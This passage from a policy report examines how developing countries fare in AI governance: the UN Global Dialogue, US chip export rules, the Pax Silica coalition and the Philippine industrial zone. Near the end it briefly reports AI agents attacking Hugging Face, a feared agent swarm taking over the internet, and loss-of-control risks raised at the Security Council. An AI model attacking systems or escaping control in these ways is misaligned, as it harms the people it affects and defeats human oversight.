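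The meeting left little time for any one country. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours on the first morning, or 44 seconds for each of the 163 delegations if shared equally. In the afternoon, the session on AI's social and economic implications ran at the same time as the one on capacity, so a country with a single delegate had to choose between them.

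Before the meeting, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador said that the Dialogue should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The outcome was a summary that she and her Estonian colleague wrote. Governments did not negotiate it, so none of them could block it, and none has promised to do what it recommends. In the UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN's digital office lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging:

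- AI has great promise and wide-ranging implications, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

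It is hard to imagine a government objecting to any of these. Jobs don't appear in any of the four.

### Why governments put capacity-building first

Only governments ranked capacity-building first in the written submissions, while most other groups chose safety. The ITU reports the order but not the margins, so the ranking is not enough to show that governments worry less than experts and campaigners about dangerous models. Capacity-building would rank first if 90 governments in 100 had chosen it, but also if 40 had, with 35 choosing safety and 25 something else.

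A government may also ask the UN for capacity-building because the UN can deliver it. Kenya can use training, data and computing power as soon as it gets them, but no UN body can make an American developer delay a model on Kenya's behalf. Asking for capacity-building also has diplomatic advantages, because a government can do it without accusing anyone. China has encouraged this emphasis, and its delegate told the General Assembly in February that the panel should treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

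The two priorities also overlap. The panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. For example, it said that safeguards designed elsewhere might miss an East African scam that works through mobile payments in a local language. A country needs its own testers to find such problems, and training them would count as capacity-building.

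Many of those who put safety first were probably from Africa or Asia, since most suggestions came from those regions and civil society was the largest group. The ranking therefore also does not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. A government may want different things from the UN than its citizens do.

Neither priority does much to help call-centre workers. A country could gain a data centre and 500 trained engineers while losing thousands of outsourcing jobs. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, criticise the Dialogue for assuming that more access to AI is always good and for paying too little attention to who profits from its spread. Their objection is useful to exposed countries because the AI tools that aid programmes help these countries adopt may also help their clients stop outsourcing to them.

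### What the eight countries asked for

Public evidence of individual requests is thin. The table includes roles and requests elsewhere in the UN as well as in Geneva.

| Country | National on the panel | Documented role or request |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | None | Co-led the talks on resolution 79/325; proposed basic compatibility between national rules by 2027 |
| Philippines | Maria Ressa, co-chair | None found |
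| Bangladesh | None | Foreign minister chaired the 2026 General Assembly debate |
| Pakistan | Bilal Mateen | Called for UN rules on military AI |
| India | Balaraman Ravindran | None found |
| Egypt | Mennatallah El-Assady | None found |
| South Africa | Vukosi Marivate | None found |
| Kenya | None | None found |

Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that countries reach "minimum viable interoperability" between their national rules by 2027, according to *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) from the British think tank Chatham House. Chatham House suggests that this could mean common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reporting. It would help a software firm in San José with clients in several countries avoid having to prove the same thing to each regulator.

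The co-chairs' fourth area of convergence calls for "interoperable approaches", but this is weak evidence that Costa Rica influenced it, because the Assembly had made interoperability one of the Dialogue's topics a year earlier and the word was in the title of the governments' session. Costa Rica's distinctive contribution was the deadline, which is not in any of the four areas.

Developing countries did somewhat better as a group. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for AI infrastructure funding, partnerships to build capacity and a real part in setting standards. The co-chairs' second area covers much of this in general terms, but it mentions "sustained investment" rather than the Global Fund on AI that the South Centre wanted.

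The South Centre, an organisation that speaks for developing countries, refers to AI's unequal effects on workers in those countries in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It calls for a "just transition", meaning support for people who lose out from economic change. But this comes after a list of seven priorities, none of which concerns employment, so the co-chairs are hardly the only ones to blame for leaving jobs out.

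### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Britain convened a Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023, the United States convened another in December 2024, and South Korea planned a third for September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At that third meeting, Pakistan's defence minister said that the UN Charter and international law must fully govern AI, especially its military uses, according to Arab News' *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI* (2025).

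On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Security Council's presidency, called the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the risk of people losing control of it. The Council deals with peace and security, and France argued that frontier AI belongs there because it can spread dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. It would be much harder to argue that job losses are a matter of peace and security.

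Four people briefed the Council, and three of them run AI companies. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives their proposals:

| Briefer | What he proposed |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements that promote AI with safety built in |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for warnings |
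| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common tests for misuse and loss of control |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents did, and more open-source AI |

The three proposals for incident reporting have a lot in common. With a shared system, countries that use foreign models could hear about failures sooner. None of the four proposed anything specific on job losses. Altman came closest when he said that the benefits of economic growth should be "by people and for people".

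The American science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global bodies. Instead, he offered American allies a share in the technology's benefits. The United States was also making a narrow deal with China on AI incidents that week, so it did not reject all international agreements. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted countries to be free to choose their own AI technology and warned against forming a "clique" that forced others to take sides. He recommended open-source models, which Chinese companies supply. Both powers offered other countries access to AI, and both had a commercial interest in doing so.

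The clearest demand for a say came from Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology designed elsewhere. She objected that they had to accept standards and norms they had not properly helped to write, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The rules of SC 42 and the European standards committees support her objection.

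Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe later. He evidently saw frontier safety as a concern for poorer countries too.

The Council could in theory go further than any other forum described so far, because it can pass binding resolutions. But a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto, so the United States can block one that the other 14 members support. Pakistan, the only one of the eight countries with a seat in 2026, had a vote but no veto. The September meeting was a briefing, and members did not vote on rules for AI.

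### From five delegations to 128

Interest was much broader in the General Assembly's annual debate the same week. The Center on International Cooperation reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, pointed out the increase while chairing the debate. He asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears the risks and who is accountable when it does harm.

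The fact that 128 governments raised AI in speeches makes it harder to argue that most countries have no interest in the subject. But they were not necessarily making demands, and they may have had different reasons for raising it. The UN's account identified the main concerns as control, accountability and fair access, not employment.

Rahman's role could matter more than the speeches. The Assembly's president, who normally chairs the debate, also appoints the two co-chairs of each Global Dialogue, and they choose its main topics. A president is supposed to act for all members, but Bangladesh may have more influence over the 2027 agenda than it has had in any other forum.

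### Whether an equal seat corrects the imbalance

When the Dialogue opened, the ITU said the forum "corrects" the imbalance between the countries that shape AI governance and those most exposed to AI's consequences, because every government had an equal seat and full standing to shape the outcome.

Governments had equal standing only to influence a summary that two ambassadors wrote and nobody has to follow. The few people whose decisions matter most had no obligation to listen. The panel reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and that private companies produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025. Even if every other UN member had agreed on a rule in Geneva, it would have had no legal force in the United States.

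Countries that attend on equal terms may still not have equal influence. A ministry with a large AI team can prepare a position on every theme, while a small mission in Geneva may have one diplomat covering AI along with trade and health. Participants at an event in Geneva that week, held by the technology and human rights group Global Network Initiative, complained that UN processes had not explained how contributions affect the results. A government or union that made a submission about call centres can't easily tell whether anyone used it.

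American opposition has also grown, and the UN cannot make the country take part. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, voted against appointing the panel's members in February, stayed away in July and argued against global governance in September.

Defenders of the UN process can accept all of this and still argue that the panel and the Dialogue are worth having. Guterres said the panel's work would let all states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, as quoted by Newsday. States will remain unequal, but a free assessment is worth more to Bangladesh than to the United States, which has its own testing centre. The UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings, and the panel can publish an unwelcome finding about outsourcing without asking the countries or companies concerned. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's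 climate panel line by line, which gives them a stake in the text but also a chance to soften it.

Regular meetings can also keep a subject on the agenda more easily than AI summits that change hosts each time. Chatham House concedes that the Dialogue can't constrain the United States or China, but argues that other countries could use it to link their efforts and agree on common technical terms. It also notes that a new Secretary-General couldn't abolish the Dialogue alone, but might neglect it.

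Aneja and Gupta reply that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of AI's harms, and that more talk is no substitute for action. They want the UN to set out compulsory disclosures and give regulators practical tools, such as rules for public purchasing. They have a strong case on most subjects, but the evidence on outsourced work is still poor, as the panel's own report shows, so an exposed country has more to gain from research than they allow. A finding that AI had cut entry-level hiring across several exporting countries would give their governments evidence to use in trade talks and negotiations with clients.

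The second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, will be a better test of the case for a permanent forum, because governments are supposed to agree on a text of their own. The need for agreement will give small countries some power over the wording, but also any large country that wants a weak text. If the United States stays away again, the others may find it easier to agree, but the country with the most frontier developers will not have agreed to the text.

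## Access to advanced chips: American export rules and Pax Silica

The United States could stay away from the UN's AI meeting in Geneva without losing much, but few countries that want their own AI can do without American technology. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips that train and run advanced models, and the US government decides which countries may buy them freely. It also leads Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Three of the eight countries have joined it.

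### How one government controls the supply

Most of the manufacturing takes place outside the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, using equipment from several countries, including machines from the Dutch company ASML. American export law still applies, because it covers foreign-made chips if their makers used certain American technology or software, and practically every maker of advanced chips does.

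The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Before shipping chips abroad, a seller has to check four things:

1. How powerful is the chip?
2. Which country is it going to, and where does the buyer have its headquarters?
3. Who will use it?
4. What will they use it for?

The answers determine whether the seller needs a licence, which the bureau can refuse. For the first question, the main measure is:

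total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training frontier models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. This gives it a score of about 15,800, more than three times the main export control's threshold of 4,800.

The buyer's government can lobby in Washington or promise to prevent smuggling, but it has no formal say in where the threshold lies or which countries need a licence.

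These rules have little direct effect on outsourced jobs. An American phone company can automate its billing calls using chips in Texas, and the call centre in Cebu loses the contract without any chips being exported. Access to chips matters more to a country that wants to run models under its own control, test foreign models on its own machines or sell AI services abroad. Without chips, it has to rent computing power from foreign companies on their terms.

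### The three tiers of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted all countries by how far the United States trusted them with advanced chips.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom | Almost no limits |
| Second | Most of the world, including all eight countries | A national cap on large purchases |
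| Third | Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia | Effectively barred |

The usual cap for a country in the second tier was 790 million units of processing performance for the three years from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 units each. The American company xAI had put twice that many into a single data centre in Memphis in 2024. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year, did not count towards the cap. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.

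Large American cloud companies could also get approval to build data centres in second-tier countries without the chips counting towards the cap. The rule made it easier for Kenya or the Philippines to host an American company's computing power than to buy a large amount of their own. It also controlled the export of unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for the most powerful models. This made it one of the few government rules aimed directly at frontier models.

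All eight countries were in the second tier, although their relations with the United States differed widely. The Philippines is a treaty ally, and India had spent years building a technology partnership with Washington. Exposure to automation was not a factor in assigning countries to tiers.

Nothing public suggests that the bureau consulted any of the eight beforehand. It issued the framework as an "interim final rule", which lets an American agency put a rule into effect before collecting comments. Foreign governments could comment, like anyone else, during the following 120 days. By the scale this report uses, the eight did not have even the weakest kind of voice in the drafting.

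The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so the caps never took effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Resentment in those countries may have had some influence on the withdrawal, but American chip companies had also fought the rule, and they had far more access to the people making the decision.

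### Licences and export promotion after the tiers

The withdrawal left in place the licensing rules of October 2023, which the department has since amended. Those rules required a licence to send advanced chips to more than 40 countries, mostly because of concerns about China, Russia or the spread of missile technology. Of the eight countries, only Egypt and Pakistan were on the list. A company in Kenya or Costa Rica could buy chips more freely than one in Egypt or Pakistan, unless its parent company was Chinese.

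The administration has meanwhile put more effort into selling American AI abroad. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes measures announced in February 2026 to help foreign buyers, including a new World Bank fund for countries that have trouble adopting AI, loans from American export and development agencies, and technical volunteers to help governments use AI in public services. As part of the same package, NIST, the American standards agency, is preparing standards for AI agents. Like the ISO standards, these could speed up automation, and so could affect call-centre workers more than any chip licence.

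*Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that the United States concentrates its chip diplomacy on the newest technology and keeps markets open for earlier generations because Nvidia's foreign sales help pay for its next design, which preserves a lead of about 18 months over China. On this account, the United States is willing to sell older chips to a country such as Kenya, for which money and electricity are probably bigger obstacles than licences. But Kenya's access still depends on a policy that Washington has changed twice in one year and could change again without consulting anyone.

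### What the Pax Silica Declaration commits its signatories to

Pax Silica began in Washington on 12 December 2025. Its founding text is about a page and a half long and not legally binding. The signatories want to cooperate on every layer of the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". They intend to protect private investment from dumping, screen foreign investment more carefully and cooperate in enforcing rules that restrict access to sensitive technology. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* listed coordinated export controls among the expected early work.

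The signatories come closest to promising chips when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They don't set a quantity, price or date, or define a trusted partner, so the Philippines couldn't use this wording to demand chips.

The Declaration doesn't mention jobs, workers or outsourcing. It comes closest in a sentence supporting AI developers and vendors who will "renew legacy industries", which could include call centres.

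The original version invokes Donald Trump's wish for a new kind of economic diplomacy under American leadership, so the first draft was very likely American. The Lithuanian government's website has a milder version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*. The main differences are these:

| Original of December 2025 | Milder version |
|---|---|
| Recalls Trump's call for American leadership | Doesn't mention Trump |
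| Wants to reduce "coercive dependencies" | Wants to reduce "excessive dependencies" |
| Objects to "state-backed overcapacity" | Objects to "overcapacity" |
| Would protect technology from "countries or entities of concern" | Would protect it from "undue access", without saying whose |
| Would build "only trusted information networks" | Would build "trusted information networks" |

Every change makes the text less openly hostile to China or less tied to the American president. Someone evidently persuaded the United States to accept the changes. It seems most likely to have been European governments, since Lithuania belongs to the EU and the EU itself signed in June 2026, but the public record doesn't confirm this. Governments that join late can therefore have some say over the wording if they matter enough to Washington. Neither version contains anything that looks like a request from a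 country that exports office work.

### Who belongs and who decides

By August 2026, 25 countries had signed the Declaration, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. Members among the eight countries are in italics.

| Signed | Members |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
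| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | *India* |
| March 2026 | Sweden |
| April 2026 | Finland, *Philippines* |
| May 2026 | Norway |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, *Costa Rica*, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal |
| July 2026 | Italy |

The EU signed separately in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Netherlands began as a non-signing partner, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member too. Canada, Estonia and Taiwan have been observers, so Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, is not a full member. In August an American envoy, Sergio Gor, invited Bangladesh to join. Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa are outside the group.

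The Declaration sets no conditions for joining and no procedure for admitting new members. The Washington think tank CEPA complained early on that the criteria were unclear and the commitments vague. Most founders control some important part of the supply chain, such as chemicals and optics in Japan or minerals in Australia. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs the initiative, described it at CSIS, another Washington think tank, as a coalition of "the world's most technologically advanced economies". This description fits some members, such as Japan, better than others, such as Paraguay.

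Pax Silica's wider membership suggests that the aim has changed, or at least the entry requirements. When Singapore was the only Southeast Asian member, Anant Shivraj of the Boston Consulting Group told Fortune (2025) that the first wave was about countries able to provide long-term control and security, and that the group might well expand. The Philippines joined within four months.

Members of Pax Silica have no vote and no council to vote in. Helberg chaired the second summit, in June 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), he calls the initiative flexible and "a two-way street" in which members help to set priorities. He may mean this, because the United States needs its partners' minerals, factories and money, as ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* points out. A member with a scarce resource can press its case in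 private, but a government that loses the argument has no rule to appeal to. Helberg also spoke of expanding the coalition "in a way that we think makes sense for the group", without making it entirely clear who "we" refers to.

The United States also controls the money. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. That is a little over two days' revenue for the Philippine outsourcing industry, although private and sovereign-wealth investors are meant to add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the sum Congress had approved or the department had spent.

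A second project offers up to $50 million for an AI system that checks cargo in Panama, with possible expansion elsewhere. The system would combine shipping records and customs declarations to choose which cargo to inspect and which to let through quickly. Panama's customs law would still apply, but whoever designs the system will influence which companies count as trusted shippers. A small member can evidently get a useful project out of Pax Silica, but that does not amount to a say in what the coalition does.

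### A statement against strict regulation

In June, 35 governments also signed a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to favour growth-friendly policies over strict regulation of AI. Pax Silica had 24 member countries at the time, so at least about ten of the signatories were outside the coalition.

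This statement has more to do with frontier AI governance than the Declaration does. It isn't binding, but a government that has signed it will find it awkward to call for compulsory tests of frontier models at the UN's next Global Dialogue. American developers can also cite it when a signatory proposes a strict rule. A country that hopes for American chips or investment may consider this a small concession, especially if it had no plans to regulate frontier developers. The concession may be larger than it looks for a country that depends on foreign models and can't easily check them.

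### How India got in

India was not in the founding group, and the opposition Congress party mocked Prime Minister Modi for it. Ten weeks later, on 20 February 2026, India signed the Declaration and a bilateral statement on AI with the United States during the New Delhi summit.

India is an attractive partner because it has a very large market, many chip engineers and a growing semiconductor industry. It is also the most populous country that the United States could hope to keep out of China's technological orbit. Some of India's engineers work in the same IT firms that AI is now changing, but Washington wanted them for their skills, not because of the risk to their younger colleagues' jobs.

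It is less clear what India gets in return. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes considerable confusion in India about what the government had joined. Much of the Indian press presented Pax Silica as a club of chip producers, and some commentators thought its members could cut others off from the semiconductor supply chain. Gor, the American ambassador in New Delhi, spoke of building a silicon supply chain, but the State Department had said all along that the initiative was more about AI than chips.

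The difference matters to India because a chip club might help it build factories, while an AI coalition led by the United States, the largest seller of AI, might mainly help it buy American models and data-centre equipment. Indian IT firms would use these to do the same work with fewer graduates. Both could happen, but the purchases would probably come first, because a chip factory takes years to build.

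### What the Philippines offered

The Philippines signed on to Pax Silica in April 2026 and agreed to plan an industrial zone of about 1,620 hectares (4,000 acres) at New Clark City in Tarlac province, north of Manila. The State Department presented the zone as the first industrial hub under Pax Silica. The country also has nickel, copper, cobalt and chromite, which American and Israeli officials have described as useful to their own industries.

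| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Brought | Market, engineers, chip industry | Land for an industrial zone, minerals, a military alliance |
| Signed alongside | A bilateral statement on AI | Plans for the zone at New Clark City |
| Main hope | A place in the AI and chip supply chain | Factories, investment and closer defence ties |
| Service jobs in the Declaration | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

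President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. promised in his State of the Nation Address in July that the zone would bring "quality jobs", make Philippine industry more competitive and strengthen the country's position in the global AI industry (Giella, 2026, *Why Donald Trump's AI Pax Silica Project Prompted Protests in Philippines*). These would be new manufacturing jobs. Some former call-centre agents might get them, but ten years of handling insurance claims in English gives an applicant little advantage for a job testing circuit boards in Tarlac.

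The government's plan still makes sense as a way to spread its risks, because the country earns 64 percent of its services exports from one exposed industry. Philippine supporters of the zone also hope that local firms will learn from foreign ones and move into more profitable stages of chip production, though they warn that this will require policies to protect domestic producers. Some countries have built successful industries this way, but others have ended up with fenced-off assembly plants that buy little from local suppliers. Much of the outcome in the Philippines depends on contracts that the public has not seen.

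The other half of the case is security. Ragas argues in *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* that the Philippines can use its new economic importance to get stronger defence commitments from other countries, as Taiwan has done with its chips. The comparison is generous, because Taiwan makes chips that nobody else can make in the same quantity, while the Philippine zone is still a plan. But Manila is in a long dispute with Beijing over the South China Sea, and American factories on Philippine territory could plausibly give Washington another reason to care about the country's security.

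### The argument over American law

The dispute over the zone became serious in May 2026. During a visit by Helberg on 18 May, Joshua Bingcang, head of the Philippine agency that owns the land, said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity. He said the Philippine government had refused and that Philippine law would apply.

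A week later Helberg denied seeking immunity. He said his earlier remarks had been taken out of context and that the United States only wanted investors to have legal certainty. A State Department spokesperson later declined to explain why the two accounts differed, and without the negotiating papers it is hard to know which is right.

If Bingcang's account is accurate, this is the clearest case so far of one of the eight countries successfully rejecting an American request on AI. The government could refuse because it owned the land in Tarlac. Its veto applied only to that land and gave it no influence over which models American companies release or how those models affect the country's call centres.

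Makabayan, a left-wing group in the Philippine Congress, argued that special legal arrangements for foreigners might violate the constitution. The government's refusal addresses the broadest version of that complaint but leaves open which tax breaks, labour rules or dispute procedures the zone's companies will get. Those could matter more in practice than immunity for a few officials.

### Land, water and minerals

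Farmers' and fishers' organisations objected within days of the signing. Kilusang Magbubukid ng Pilipinas, a national peasant movement, called the zone a "massive sellout" that would turn farmland over to industry and drive people from their homes. Indigenous groups fear disruption to their communities, and their delegates later joined the protests in Manila, according to *BAYAN groups protest Trump visit, oppose Pax Silica Initiative* (Madrid, 2026).

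A coalition of scientists and technology workers, including the Computer Professionals' Union, warned that the Philippines would supply raw minerals while the profitable design and manufacturing stayed abroad. This is the most serious objection to the government's case, because if the coalition is right, the project won't achieve the government's own goal of moving into better-paid industry. The Declaration doesn't resolve this concern, since it doesn't specify which members will do which part of the work.

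Environmental groups are worried about water, electricity and industrial waste. The risk depends partly on what is built in the zone, and sources disagree about that. Giella describes it as a data-centre hub, while the Philippine trade department said in August that it would concentrate on advanced manufacturing instead. Data centres use a lot of electricity and employ few people once running. Factories employ more, but chip production uses large amounts of very pure water and produces hazardous waste.

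Ceferino Rodolfo, a trade undersecretary, replied that the foreign companies would have to pay for the social costs of their projects without government subsidies. That is a good principle if officials can measure the costs and enforce payment, though it helps less when a family has already lost its land.

Some activists say that if the zone becomes important to American supply chains, an enemy would have a reason to attack it. Ragas's point that the zone would make allies more eager to defend the country could also be true, so the Philippines might become both better protected and a more likely target.

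Most of the reported objections concern territory, and few concern the call centres. This is understandable, because people can organise against bulldozers more easily than against a slow decline in entry-level hiring. But it means the country's loudest public argument about AI policy has largely left out its most exposed industry.

### The ASEAN summit protests

The protests grew before the November 2026 summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in Manila, which Trump was due to attend. On 15 November demonstrators tried to march to the summit venue from Liwasang Bonifacio, a square in central Manila, but police blocked them. *Protesters Arrested Amid Tensions at ASEAN Summit in Manila* (Apacible, 2026) reported nine arrests there and allegations that officers had used excessive force, damaged vehicles and seized equipment.

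The total for the day was much higher. Giella reports more than 300 arrests in Manila and Muntinlupa, a city to the south. *Police Brutality and Mass Arrests Ensue as ASEAN Summit Convenes in Manila*, by the campaign group ICHRP, counts over 330, and Human Rights Watch's *Philippine Police Detain Hundreds Protesting Trump Visit* (2026) reports at least 245 detentions. The figures may cover different places and times.

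About 2,000 people demonstrated on 17 November before Trump arrived, according to The Straits Times' *Trump heads to ASEAN summit as protesters take to the streets* (2026). Avila's *3 UN experts press the Philippines over mass detentions* (2026) reported that three UN experts then questioned the Philippine government about mass detentions.

Many of the protesters had come to oppose Trump himself or the war in Iran, and did not necessarily oppose the zone. But Pax Silica was a main target, and the organisers' demands included more openness about the project and better protection for the people living near it. Gabriela, a women's organisation that helped to lead the protests, addressed a statement to the UN Secretary-General, who was in Manila for the summit. Going to the UN was reasonable for people who had no place in the talks between Manila and Washington, though the UN has no power over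 the zone either.

### The November supply-chain pact

On 15 November, the day of the mass arrests in Manila, some Pax Silica members signed another text at a "Founders Retreat" Helberg convened in San Francisco. The Financial Times first reported the signing and counted nine governments, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Later accounts add Singapore. Bureaucracy Times lists ten signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

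The San Francisco Declaration treats the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility. The signatories promise to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that could give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage if stolen or illegally transferred, as 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, reported for the Korean news site iNews24. That description could easily cover the weights of frontier models as well as chips. The signatories also plan five working groups:

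- innovation policy
- adoption of advanced AI
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

Like the first Declaration, this one leaves open how governments will carry it out. Members could use working groups to turn general aims into common practice on, for example, who may handle sensitive chips or how a data centre must guard a model. Officials in those groups would help draft practices that countries outside them would receive only once finished.

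India is a signatory, so the pact doesn't exclude all of the eight. The Philippines and Costa Rica are not signatories, although both belong to Pax Silica. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle". Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so and objects mainly to China's exclusion, but the description is fair for the current list.

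The Philippines' absence may reflect the order of joining, since the ten signatories are the first ten countries that signed the original Declaration, with India the tenth. The Philippines was also hosting a summit that day. However, Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week. Germany joined Pax Silica two months after the Philippines, so if Germany signs and the Philippines doesn't, the order of joining can't be the reason. A more likely reason would then be that the pact concerns secrets worth stealing, and Germany has more of them than the Philippines.

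The table puts the eight countries' positions together. The second column shows whether the rules of October 2023 required a licence for advanced chips.

| Country | Licence | Pax Silica | Highest documented level of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Member | Signed both declarations; can help to draft in the working groups |
| Philippines | No | Member | Signed the first; negotiated over its own zone |
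| Costa Rica | No | Member | Signed the first |
| Bangladesh | No | Invited | None |
| Kenya | No | Outside | None |
| South Africa | No | Outside | None |
| Egypt | Yes | Outside | None |
| Pakistan | Yes | Outside | None |

Kenya's absence from Pax Silica is notable because, of the eight countries, only Kenya belongs to the international network that tests advanced models. Its technical work on safety has evidently not earned it a place in the supply chain talks. Countries outside Pax Silica keep some freedom to deal with both the United States and China, but members may have that freedom too, since Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both Pax Silica and its Chinese-led counterpart, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

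The Philippines has the most to lose from the pact's present membership. It is due to host Pax Silica's first industrial zone, and one of the five working groups will deal with secure industrial hubs. Any security conditions that group sets for such hubs could affect which companies can invest at New Clark City, whom they can hire and what they can sell to China. Manila has a strong case for a seat in the group, and would do better to make it before the contracts are signed.

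## Talks among the United States, China and the leading AI companies

Chip rules and Pax Silica affect who can buy AI. Far fewer people, mainly the heads of a few companies and the two governments that could restrain them, decide how fast the most capable models improve. These executives and governments held a series of talks in the autumn of 2026 about the pace and dangers of frontier AI, and none of the eight countries took part.

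### What the companies proposed, and what they promised

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in social media posts, according to Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). The four biggest labs took nine hours to back the idea, Berkowitz wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

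Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He did not propose to stop training models, but thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

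1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

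Only Anthropic made a firm commitment, and only to the first step. It had begun working with such evaluators by November. The other company heads had endorsed a slower pace without promising one. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that any of the companies could slow down alone at any time, but that competition and the prospect of profit discourage them from doing so.

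Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its head, Amodei, proposed slowing it. A slower race can benefit the leading company, though this doesn't make Amodei's fears wrong.

On 29 September, President Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks for each company: controls on its models, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

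The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding", and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may advance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

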